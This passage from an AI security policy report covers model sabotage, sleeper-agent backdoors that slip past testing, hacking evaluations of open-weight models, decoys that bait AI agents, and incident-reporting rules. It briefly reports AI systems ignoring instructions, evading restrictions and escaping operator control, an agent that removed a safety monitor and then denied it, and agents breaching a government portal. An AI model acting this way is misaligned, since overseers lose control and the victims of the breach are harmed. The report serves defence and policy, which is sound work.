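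The recording may have gone on for weeks before the sweep found the device. Investigators think someone planted the device only about two days before the sweep, but prosecutors say that recordings on Alfozan's computer date from throughout September, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) reports that the criminal complaint also cites security footage of him near the room, which he was not authorized to enter, on nearly a dozen occasions that month. OpenAI seems to have connected this evidence only after it found the device.

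Both men were foreign nationals with the legal right to live in the United States, and Mint quotes the head of a campaign group who sees foreign nationals at AI companies as a security concern. Two cases are far too few to show that foreign staff are a greater risk than citizens. Monitoring where employees go and what they copy also works on employees of any nationality.

### Why sabotage is harder to find

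Theft leaves traces in network traffic because the thief has to move data out. Sabotage can be harder to detect because it may take only one small change, after which the model still runs and customers see nothing wrong. The harm may come years later, or only when a signal triggers it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, points out that if a foreign state plants a flaw for use in wartime, the company loses no money in peacetime. The company therefore has less reason to look for such flaws.

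Checking whether someone has altered a finished file is fairly easy. The developer computes a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that works as a fingerprint, and stores it somewhere safe for later comparison. Changing even one number in a trillion-parameter model changes the fingerprint. The same method works for training data. But a compromised model will still match its fingerprint if the data were already corrupt when the developer collected them, or if a saboteur interfered during training.

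The developer then has to look for the sabotage in the model's behaviour, and ordinary testing is bad at this. Researchers have built "sleeper agent" models that appear harmless in evaluations and misbehave later. Suppose a hidden instruction takes effect on a phrase that turns up in one of every 10 million ordinary requests. A test with 100,000 such requests has about a 1% chance of including it:

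1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^100,000 ≈ 0.01

On a service with 100 million exchanges a day, the same phrase would appear about ten times a day, and no one would know to look for it. A careful saboteur would choose a phrase that nobody else uses, which even a much bigger test would almost certainly miss.

In its February 2026 report on the sabotage risks of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it expects backdoors from deliberate data poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch" (quoted in NDTV, 2026). A backdoor here means hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. The report is mainly about whether the model itself might commit sabotage, for example by slipping vulnerabilities into code it writes for its developer. Anthropic lists monitoring of employees' Claude Code sessions and of proposed code changes among its safeguards. These checks could also catch a human saboteur who works through code,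 but probably not one who corrupts a public web page that the developer later collects.

Researchers cannot yet reliably find a backdoor in a finished model, so a developer gains more from protecting the process that produces the model than from inspecting the result. The developer can record where each batch of data came from, require two people to approve any change to the training code, and take cryptographic fingerprints at every stage. If a problem appears, the developer can use those records to narrow down when it began and which earlier copy is likely to be clean.

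### Help from the NSA or a national programme

A company at level 3 can't be expected to beat a foreign intelligence service alone, and the two main American proposals offer very different amounts of help. In the smaller one, Rosen and Covino propose that the NSA offer voluntary threat detection, building on its AI Security Center's existing partnerships with industry. The NSA knows things about foreign hackers that no company can learn from its own logs, so it might recognise an intrusion that looks like routine maintenance to everyone else. The plan needs no new buildings, and Rosen and Covino don't say what it would cost.

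IFP, whose essay shares authors with the 2024 RAND report, proposes a national programme to make level 5 possible within two to three years. It would include:

- data centres that the government owns and private partners help to run, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars
- research on secure chips and software
- stricter screening of staff with access to sensitive systems
- simulated attacks every three months by the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA

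$20 billion would be 2,000 times CAISSI's annual allocation, but only about 6% of what the four biggest technology investors were expected to put into AI in 2025. IFP's timetable looks optimistic. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 attempt to turn level 5 into specific requirements, aims for 2028 or 2029 and concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because they take years to arrange.

Slower research is probably a bigger obstacle than cost. Rosen told the Financial Times that stronger protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and limiting employees' access, all of which could slow development. IFP replies that building the tools doesn't slow anyone down until someone has to use them. That is true, but as IFP acknowledges, a company won't want to use them while its competitors don't. IFP's first prototypes would only run finished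 models, which would avoid delaying training but leave models exposed during it, when sabotage is hardest to detect.

Rosen and Covino suggest a small trial of the same kind, partly to find out what high security costs. Running one would be sensible before anyone commits tens of billions.

Inviting an intelligence agency into a private company carries risks. The NSA's director already decides which models count as covered frontier models, so a developer that asks the agency for help would reveal its weaknesses to the official who makes that decision. The agency also spies on foreigners, and the developers' many foreign customers may suspect that sensors installed to protect the weights can also read their conversations. A contract could restrict the sensors to the machines that store weights and let an outside auditor inspect what the NSA receives. Developers could also turn to a civilian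 agency instead. The Cipher Brief points to an Energy Department programme that shares information about cyber risks with electricity companies. But a civilian agency would still need the NSA's intelligence to be much use against a foreign state.

Some people would go beyond voluntary help and require companies to improve their security. Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, told the Financial Times that the companies "could do a lot more" and should have to. Wiblin, a podcast host who covers AI policy, suggests that Congress could make companies fix the problem before they train more powerful models. He thinks China may already be stealing weights, but offers no evidence. It is difficult to choose which security level such a law should require. IFP writes that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier models and defend them against the most capable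 states, so requiring level 5 now would halt training for years. Companies could meet level 3 soon, but the Chinese intelligence services would still be roughly as able to steal weights as they are today.

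## Finding threats from models that no developer can monitor

The Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, so nobody has to steal them. People who run the model on their own machines send nothing to Z.ai, so the company has no requests to screen, accounts to ban or payments to trace. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that such a release is permanent and that users can remove the model's safeguards.

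Models that no developer can monitor are the largest gap in coverage, and better monitoring elsewhere may widen it because hostile users can switch to private copies. For example, if developers catch 90% of the hostile users on their own services, and stricter screening raises the share of hostile users running private copies from 30% to 50%, the share caught overall falls from 63% to 45%. The real share running private copies is unknown because nobody can count the copies.

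Hosting companies can monitor some use of open-weight models. Many customers pay these companies to run a model for them, and the companies can screen requests much as a developer would. They also hold the weights, so they could train activation probes. OpenAI's October proposal would give them security duties. But a user turned away by one host can try another, or rent machines and run the model themselves.

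### How far open-weight models lag

Testers measure how far an open-weight model trails closed ones by finding an older closed model with similar scores and counting the months between the two releases. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its index combines many tests of general ability, so the delay for hacking or biology could be longer or shorter. The scores are also uncertain. The confidence interval for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April, is nearly 11 points wide, which is more than the average gap of 8 points between open and closed models. Some of that error probably affects both kinds of model equally.

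UK AISI looked only at hacking and estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In a long simulated network attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November. UK AISI considers the longer test weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also thinks its setup slightly underestimated what the open-weight models can do.

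Other estimates vary more. CAISI (2026), since renamed CAISSI, also matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to Opus 4.6, but its overall ability to a model from December, six months earlier. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind overall. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the general gap had widened slightly since October 2025, while UK AISI found that the hacking gap had narrowed from its earlier range of six to ten months. Both could be right, since they measure different abilities.

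All these figures show how long an earlier lead lasted. UK AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would match the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Part of the answer came within weeks. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could be due to chance. On that one benchmark, the lead had lasted between four and five months.

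Z.ai's own results show a larger gap with Anthropic's newer Mythos 5. On the same benchmark, Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5, according to Baptista and Chen, who noted that the figures had not been independently verified. They are much higher than Anthropic's, presumably because they include credit for partial progress. A government planning its defences would be wise to assume four months, since preparing too early does less harm than preparing too late.

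### Irregular's tests of GLM-5.3

Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models, had GLM-5.3 attempt 13 multi-stage attacks on simulated networks. The model completed three at least once and refused none, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. This was Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, although the tests were not identical.

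Open-weight models had improved quickly on these scenarios. GLM-5.2 solved none of them, according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 became the first open-weight model to complete one, in August, two months before GLM-5.3 completed three. Completing a scenario at least once is weak evidence of reliability, since one success in 20 attempts would count, but an attacker can keep trying.

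Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 relied heavily on remembered code. In one test, the model had to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source programs. Remembered code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The rules allowed this, but the results may overstate how well the model would do on unfamiliar software. In other tests, the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory after researchers had told it not to.

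That matters to honest operators as well, because an agent that ignores one instruction may ignore a limit on its authority. Reuters identified at least 20 studies and evaluations of deception, concealed failures or attempts to get around restrictions by agents running on Chinese models. It found no evidence that any of these agents had escaped their operators' control, although agents at US companies had. This is only mildly reassuring, because OpenAI found several of its cases by searching its own logs, and nobody can search the logs of every private copy of GLM-5.3.

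### Checking customers and their computing

Large models need expensive chips, which many people rent from cloud companies. A cloud company can see a customer's name, payment method and location, and how many chips the customer uses. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained powerful models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finished the rule when the administration changed a year later. Cloud companies already do some of this by checking payments and banning abusive customers.

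These checks are a poor way to catch someone using a finished model, because using one costs so little. UK AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. If a rule covered only customers who spend more than $10,000 a month, an attacker paying those prices could make over 200 runs a month with GLM-5.2, or over 8,000 with V4 Pro, without being checked. A lower limit would affect students and small firms. Attackers could still use a stolen account, a foreign cloud or their own machines.

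Chip sellers can check their customers too, and US export rules already require licences for selling the most advanced chips to China. These rules can slow the training of foreign models. But a seller doesn't know who is using a chip two years after the sale, and a criminal group running a trained model needs too few chips to stand out.

A cloud company can also examine a customer's computing without reading any data, by measuring power use, network traffic and how long the chips stay busy. This is more promising for spotting a new model in training than for catching an attack. Training a frontier model occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and they exchange data constantly, a pattern few other jobs share. A finished model does much the same calculations whether it is attacking a network or translating a document. Cloud companies already use similar signs to find hidden cryptocurrency mining,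 but recognising AI workloads is still largely a research idea, and it fails if a foreign laboratory trains in its own data centre.

Rosen and Covino propose an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, in which the main model developers and cloud companies would work with ODNI to detect and disrupt hostile agents. The cloud companies would probably be more useful than the developers against attacks that use open-weight models, since they may have some view of the machines involved.

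### Decoy servers and agent identifiers

A decoy server looks like a poorly protected computer but has no real users, so anyone who breaks in is worth studying. To tell an AI agent from an ordinary automated script, the owner can plant text that only a language model is likely to act on, then time the response. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tried this in 2024. Over about three months, its decoys recorded some eight million hacking attempts, eight of which appeared to come from AI agents.

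One in a million is a tiny share, and the figure dates from well before the hacking models of 2026. The method works regardless of which model the attacker uses or where it runs, but a spy who has already chosen a target will never visit the decoy, and a more capable agent may recognise the trap. The decoy also reveals little about who sent the agent. A steep rise in the number of agents caught would still be a useful warning, even if the decoys caught only a small fraction of all attacking agents.

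An agent identifier is a code that shows who is responsible for an AI agent, much like a number plate. The systems the agent visits can log the code, limit what the agent may do or revoke its access. Rosen and Covino want US agencies to adopt identifiers on their own networks and CISA to set common technical standards. Some companies already sign their agents' web requests so that websites can verify where the requests come from, but no general system exists.

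An attacker running a private copy of a model will leave the identifier off or steal one. A missing identifier is suspicious only when nearly every legitimate agent has one, and an agent that uses an ordinary browser can pass for a person. Identifiers are therefore most useful on a closed network, where the owner can block any agent without one. On the open internet, they mainly help trace legitimate agents that go wrong.

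### Evidence from victims and foreign laboratories

Victims can see an attack no matter which model the attacker used. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, proposes that CISA design a national system for tracking breaches. The system would match similar attacks, help decide which flaws to repair first and identify the groups responsible. Security companies already do some of this for their own customers.

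The information comes after someone has been harmed, and it leaves out break-ins that nobody notices. It also seldom reveals which model was used. Hugging Face couldn't identify the model behind the July attack until it compared evidence with OpenAI. If the attacker had used a private copy of an open-weight model, no developer could have identified it.

Rosen and Covino want ODNI to track foreign laboratories' chips, models and researchers. This intelligence could give a warning before any attack. Intelligence agencies presumably do some of this already, but they publish too little for outsiders to judge how well it works. They could easily miss a small team, or a better training method that requires no new buildings.

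American developers hold some of the evidence. Anthropic's September report described a campaign by Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) in June and July to copy Anthropic's models, and an attempt to copy the hacking skills of its Fable model. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. An intelligence office that learned of the copying promptly would have had reason to expect a model with stronger hacking skills.

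### A warning system with agreed responses

The measurable signs and agreed responses that Rosen and Covino want from ODNI would form an indicators-and-warnings system, a method that intelligence agencies have long used to watch for preparations for war. Officials also have to set the level at which each sign triggers its response. The playbook gives no worked example, but one based on UK AISI's test network might look like this:

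- **Sign:** how often a new open-weight model completes The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network.
- **Threshold:** three completions in ten attempts, as many as Mythos Preview managed in April.
- **Response:** within 48 hours, CISA warns hospitals and utilities and orders federal agencies to install all outstanding patches on systems connected to the internet.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how this might have worked. Moonshot launched the model on its own service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model had completed the attack once in ten attempts. That result would not have triggered a warning. With a threshold of one completion, CISA could have sent the warning about four days before the weights were due, which is enough time to install urgent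 patches but not to replace old equipment.

A threshold that low would also cause many false alarms. Suppose officials want a warning for a model whose true success rate is 30%, but not for one whose true rate is 10%.

| Completions needed for a warning | Chance of a false alarm (true rate 10%) | Chance of no warning (true rate 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 65% | 3% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% | 38% |
| 20 of 100 | 0.2% | 0.9% |

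A hundred runs would cost about $4,600 at UK AISI's estimated price for GLM-5.2, so officials have little reason to do only ten. Even after a hundred runs, an alarm would be false if the model had seen a description of the simulated network during training, or if it could compromise an undefended network but not one with a security team.

A warning can also come too late. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on the 22nd day after Z.ai released it, and anyone could have downloaded the model in the meantime. Officials would have more time if they began preparing when a closed model first crossed the threshold. Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones in April, and Kimi K3 did so between three and four months later, in July, so officials who had planned on a four-month gap would have been slightly late.

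The response also has to suit the time available. Rosen and Covino suggest export controls, among other responses, but these may slow only the next foreign model and can't affect weights already on the internet. They also suggest new funding for automated defence, which would take months to protect a water company. A useful plan would therefore pair each early sign with a slow response and each late sign with one that officials can carry out in days.

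### Whether to restrict open weights

Open weights can make services that depend on AI more resilient. UK AISI notes that users can host such models privately and that the provider can't change or discontinue them. When the US government suspended foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June, a foreign hospital running its own open-weight model would not have lost access to it.

Defenders also benefit from GLM-5.2. Tests by the security firms Semgrep and Graphistry suggest that it is competitive at some vulnerability-detection and investigation tasks, according to eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026). A bank can use it without sending confidential code to another company, and volunteers can use it even if they don't qualify for OpenAI's trusted-access programme. It also puts pressure on prices, since it costs roughly half as much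 to run as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

Outsiders can also examine open-weight models without the developer's permission. Anyone with the hardware can repeat Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, whereas UK AISI can test an American closed model only if the developer agrees.

The main argument for restricting open-weight models is that a mistaken release cannot be undone. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned in August that open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", as quoted in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The article countered that early tests of other open-weight models suggested the threat might be smaller than feared, citing the joint assessment of Kimi K3. In that assessment's 41 exploit tasks, Kimi K3 never ran code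 of its own choosing on the target, while the best closed models did so in about 20.

That reassurance was soon out of date, because GLM-5.3 built complete exploits when Anthropic tested it on the same benchmark. Anthropic also had a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, combine two known flaws, one recently disclosed in Chrome, into a working attack. This took 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computing, according to Kumari. OpenAI and Anthropic would gain commercially from limits on open-weight competitors, but Anthropic's results are specific enough for others to check.

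An American ban on open-weight models would remove only the American ones and leave the Chinese ones in circulation. The US review of frontier models already exempts open-weight models from both countries. Staged release seems more useful for models with dangerous hacking skills. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and worked with vetted security partners during that time. A delay of two or three months would give defenders much more time to find and repair flaws with the model's help. Western governments could require such a delay from their own developers but could only request it from Chinese ones.

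### Using the delay to harden targets

CSIS wants every organisation that uses business software to strengthen its defences, ideally within months. If developers can't monitor an open-weight model, defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers get similar tools. Attackers can't exploit a repaired flaw, whichever model they use. To defend against hacking, extra money is better spent on finding and repairing flaws than on trying to track private copies of models.

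But four months isn't long. If an organisation repairs 30% of its remaining vulnerable systems each month, 24% are still vulnerable after four months and 8% after seven, and an intruder may need only one of them. Defenders also lose the time between a closed model's debut and their own access to it. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term and thought early access for defenders could help shift the balance.

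Publishing a patch can also help attackers, because software of the kind Google reported in November can use the patch to work out the flaw. Organisations that are slow to install a patch may therefore be worse off once it is published, so governments should measure how many systems have it installed.

Each new closed model also starts another countdown, so hardening is a permanent expense. Organisations still need monitoring as well. They can watch their own networks for intruders even when no developer can watch the model, and CSIS recommends constant monitoring alongside faster repairs. CSIS acknowledges that the strongest results for AI-based monitoring and repair still come from controlled or pilot settings.

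Biological weapons differ from hacking because people can't be patched like software. UK AISI says its measurements of the delay don't support conclusions about abilities other than hacking. If an open-weight model could greatly help someone make a pathogen, governments would have to rely more on physical controls, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, and the case for withholding the weights would be much stronger.

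## Reporting incidents, sharing warnings and restoring service

After an alarm, someone has to judge how serious it is, warn the people at risk, tell the government, stop the harm, restore whatever stopped working and repair the cause. A delay at any step can waste the time gained by fast detection. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took 30 days to tell Australia about an intrusion it had already found, and better monitoring would not have shortened that wait.

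### From the alarm to the repair

Responders have to judge an incident's severity before they know much about it, and the damage they can see in the first hours is a poor guide. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the Medicare incident "minor" in terms of personal privacy. But Rhein-Zeitung's *Nach OpenAI-Vorfall* reports that the agent could also write data to an internal server. Responders would rate this incident as more severe if they went by the access gained than if they went by the data that left the system. Rating by access is safer early on, because lowering a rating later does little harm.

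The people at risk should hear first, since they can change passwords and disconnect machines while the incident is still being investigated. The message can be short, but it has to reach someone who will act on it. OpenAI sent its warning to a government agency's general email address on 10 September. Australia's cyber security centre received it several days later, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, which relays the BBC. A minister heard after that, and then the prime minister. A list of emergency contacts who answer day and night would cost little, and a developer can keep calling until somebody confirms receipt.

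Governments need other information, such as whether the same model could reach similar systems elsewhere or whether a foreign state is involved. They can also warn organisations that the developer does not know about.

Containment usually takes two parties. OpenAI could stop its agents, but only Australian officials could take the portal offline and move its data somewhere safer, which UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026) reports they did. Learning from the incident then means checking other systems for the same weakness. The portal was an old system, and Australia's Home Affairs department has ordered a stocktake of government systems by March 2027 to find configuration weaknesses that AI agents could exploit, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*.

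### Reporting duties in California, New York and the European Union

Three laws set reporting duties for developers of frontier models. The EU also has a code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with its AI Act.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Whether internal incidents count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Death or injury from loss of control, or from theft of or tampering with weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to get around controls and so raises catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | Yes, if they meet the definition |
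| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same events, after lawmakers brought the act closer to California's | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident happened | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Probably, on the same terms |
| EU AI Act, duty on the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | "Without undue delay" | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Unclear for a model that never reaches the EU market |
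| EU code of practice | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for most other harm | As above | As above |

The thresholds are high. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An incident in which an agent breaks into a company and copies its passwords would usually fall far below that.

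California's rule about deception is the most likely to catch an internal incident before anyone gets hurt. OpenAI's October case, in which an agent removed a safety monitor and then denied it, looks like a candidate. But the deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does. A company that wants to avoid reporting could easily conclude that the risk didn't rise.

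California partly makes up for this by requiring the largest developers to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use and send the summaries to the state, normally every three months. That gives officials some information about unreleased models even when nothing has gone wrong. The summaries are much less useful in an emergency because the latest one might be 11 weeks old.

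### Testing the deadlines against 84 days

OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion on 11 August, 54 days after it began, and told the Australian government on day 84. The table shows when a report would have been due if each deadline had applied and been counted from the day OpenAI found the intrusion.

| Deadline | Report due | Days after the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours (Ortega's proposal) | 12 August | 55 |
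| 72 hours (New York) | 14 August | 57 |
| 5 days (EU code, cybersecurity breach) | 16 August | 59 |
| 15 days (California) | 26 August | 69 |
| What happened | 10 September | 84 |

Even the strictest deadline would have removed only 29 of the 84 days. Most of the delay came before discovery, and a reporting deadline can't shorten that part because a company can't report an incident it hasn't discovered. A regulator could still ask every company to state in each report how long it took to detect the incident, which would reveal slow monitoring.

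When the reporting period starts matters more than whether it lasts one day or three. New York's governor described that state's period as starting when the developer determines that an incident occurred. A company could therefore spend a month establishing the facts before making that determination and still report on time. Companies would find it harder to delay a period that starts when staff have reasonable grounds to suspect an incident. This earlier start would also produce more mistaken reports, which a regulator could tolerate if companies can withdraw them without penalty.

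In the Medicare case, though, the American reporting deadlines would probably not have applied, because nobody was killed or injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The EU code's rule on cybersecurity breaches is a closer fit, but it is doubtful whether it covers a research agent that entered an Australian system. None of these rules names an Australian recipient, so OpenAI could have reported on time to California, New York and the EU without the Australian government knowing about the incident.

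Deadlines for reporting to regulators are also too long to protect victims. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between the detection of a software flaw and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The 10-hour figure may describe the fastest cases better than typical ones. If it is roughly right, a warning after 24 hours can come too late for an organisation with the same flaw. The duty to warn victims therefore needs its own deadline, set in hours.

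### An incident regime in three phases

Ortega proposes a stricter system, modelled on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biology. In the first phase, a developer writes a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk. One claim might be that the model can't help a technically skilled person without security training find and exploit flaws in realistic conditions.

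An incident is then any event that weakens a claim in the case. If a web designer with no security training used the model to break into a bank, that would count, and so would a near miss. Staff can check an event against a document instead of debating whether it feels serious.

The second phase begins when the developer discovers an incident. The developer must notify a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at the latest. If necessary, the agency coordinates emergency containment.

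In the third phase, the agency investigates the cause. It can question the model extensively, inspect some of its internal workings and demand documents and test results. Ortega doesn't expect the inspection to explain the model's behaviour, since no method can yet do that reliably, but thinks it could speed up the rest of the investigation. The agency can then order all relevant developers, not only the one that had the incident, to improve their security.

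That last power is the most valuable part of the plan, because a weakness that one company's agents exploit probably exists at its competitors. In American aviation, one body investigates accidents and another writes the rules, but Ortega would give both jobs to one agency. Separating them would be better, because an investigator that also wrote the rules has some reason to blame the people involved in an incident rather than the rules.

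The definition of an incident has two weaknesses. A developer that claims little in its national security case has little to report, so the agency would need the power to reject vague cases. If a case is detailed, each newly discovered way around the model's safeguards weakens some claim and must be reported. An agency with CAISSI's budget could then receive more reports than its staff can read, and would have to sort them by severity before investigating any.

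Ortega also limits the plan to publicly released models, but notes that developers could write such cases for internal use too. As written, the plan would not have covered most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, because they ran on an unreleased prototype.

### Hotlines and interviews with staff

A formal report is sent only if the company decides to send one, and employees may know about a problem before their managers recognise it as an incident. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which a developer's new model speeds up AI research tenfold. Some employees think the plan to let the model work on its own threatens national security, but they tell no one outside the company because they don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously.

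The paper's first remedy is regular interviews of frontier AI company employees by a government agency, as inspectors do in nuclear security and aviation. If everyone expects an interview, taking part doesn't mark anyone as a whistleblower. An interviewer can also ask about things that no employee would think to report. An interviewer who asked OpenAI's staff in June what had surprised them lately might have heard about the agents' message board before the Hugging Face attack. With enough knowledge of AI agents, the interviewer might also have recognised it as a warning.

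The second remedy is a hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency. An ordinary police operator who hears that a model has gained administrator control of a research cluster may not know whether to send officers. The hotline complements the interviews, which happen on schedule and could miss a crisis that lasts a weekend. It is open at any hour but depends on somebody deciding to call.

Both depend on legal protection. SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious risks, mainly those whose job is to assess or manage them. An engineer on another team who notices a problem by chance may have weaker protection, even though attacks and faults can occur outside the safety team's area.

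Wasil and colleagues also want plans for particular emergencies, triggers for activating them, and regular drills to test them. They recommend clearer responsibilities for each agency and fast communication channels with other countries. The Medicare case is a good argument for those channels, since a developer in one country harmed a government in another.

### Australia's 18 recommendations

The Australian government commissioned a rapid review of the incident in September and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November, without publishing the findings behind them. Bot Mutiny quotes or summarises the three that matter most for reporting:

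- **Recommendation 3:** the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents.
- **Recommendation 4:** it should explore ways to support prompt reports of incidents and near misses, such as protections for developers and others who disclose them.
- **Recommendation 8:** it should consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation, and a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm.

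The third recommendation goes further than the American laws because misaligned behaviour could count as a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt. It would cover a similar intrusion if the final law keeps this wording.

The government's announcements were firmer than the recommendations. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that AI companies will have to report immediately when their models go rogue. Ministers also plan a regulator backed by significant penalties and six obligations for developers, including rapid notification. But the bill isn't due in Parliament until 2027, and the length of the reporting period was still undecided in November.

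OpenAI has told a separate parliamentary inquiry that it would support mandatory reporting, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). In its early advice, the inquiry recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. The government would then depend less on whether a company chooses to notify it, though a single expert can't follow thousands of agents.

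Recommendations 4 and 8 work against each other. A company that might be prosecuted for failing to prevent harm has a reason to stay silent or avoid searching its old logs, which is how OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion. The review models the protection on Australia's existing "limited use" rule, which restricts how agencies can use what a company tells them about a cyber incident, including against that company. A sensible version would protect the report but not the underlying conduct. Prosecutors could still build a case from other evidence, and a company that concealed an incident would lose the protection.

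The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable, because the companies are so rich that fines hardly affect them. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation supports his point. Criminal liability would make executives take the rules more seriously, but it would also make their lawyers more cautious about incident reports and slow them down when speed matters most.

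### Four places to gather warnings

A report sent to one regulator protects few people unless someone combines it with other evidence and passes on a warning. The US has one official body for part of this job, and there are several proposals for the rest.

| Place | Status | What it collects | Who gets the warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI cybersecurity clearinghouse | Ordered in June 2026, led by the Treasury | Flaws in software | Software makers and operators of critical infrastructure |
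| Intelligence-led hub | Proposed by Rosen and Covino | Classified intelligence, companies' risk reports and outside tests | Federal agencies and industry, at suitable levels of secrecy |
| AI Threat Fusion Center | Proposed by Hersman in July 2026 | Classified intelligence and companies' evidence about hostile users, starting with weapons of mass destruction | Cleared staff in government and frontier AI companies |
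| Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange | Proposed by Rosen and Covino | Signs of hostile agents seen by model and cloud companies | Its members |

Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days to form the clearinghouse in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is to coordinate the search for software flaws, verify reported flaws, decide which to repair first and help distribute the patches. Coordination is useful because AI can find flaws faster than volunteers can repair them. If four companies scan the same program, its two maintainers may get the same report four times, along with dozens of false ones. The clearinghouse's task is limited to software and does not cover hostile users, escaped agents or biological threats.

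Rosen and Covino propose a broader hub, in which ODNI would combine secret reports about foreign groups with what CAISSI learns from developers and testers, then send warnings to the Chief AI Officer of each federal agency, to CISA and to industry. Once an incident crossed a set level of severity, the playbook's emergency council would ask its reserve of vetted experts to assess the threat and the response plans, giving officials a shared technical judgement before they act.

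Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues that it is easier to share information about hacking threats than about biological weapons. Cyberattacks are common, and companies already have organisations for exchanging unclassified information about them. For biological weapons, there are few past cases, much of the relevant intelligence is highly classified, and there is no established channel between government and AI companies. A developer that wants to train a classifier for biological threats may therefore have to guess what real weapons programmes are trying to do.

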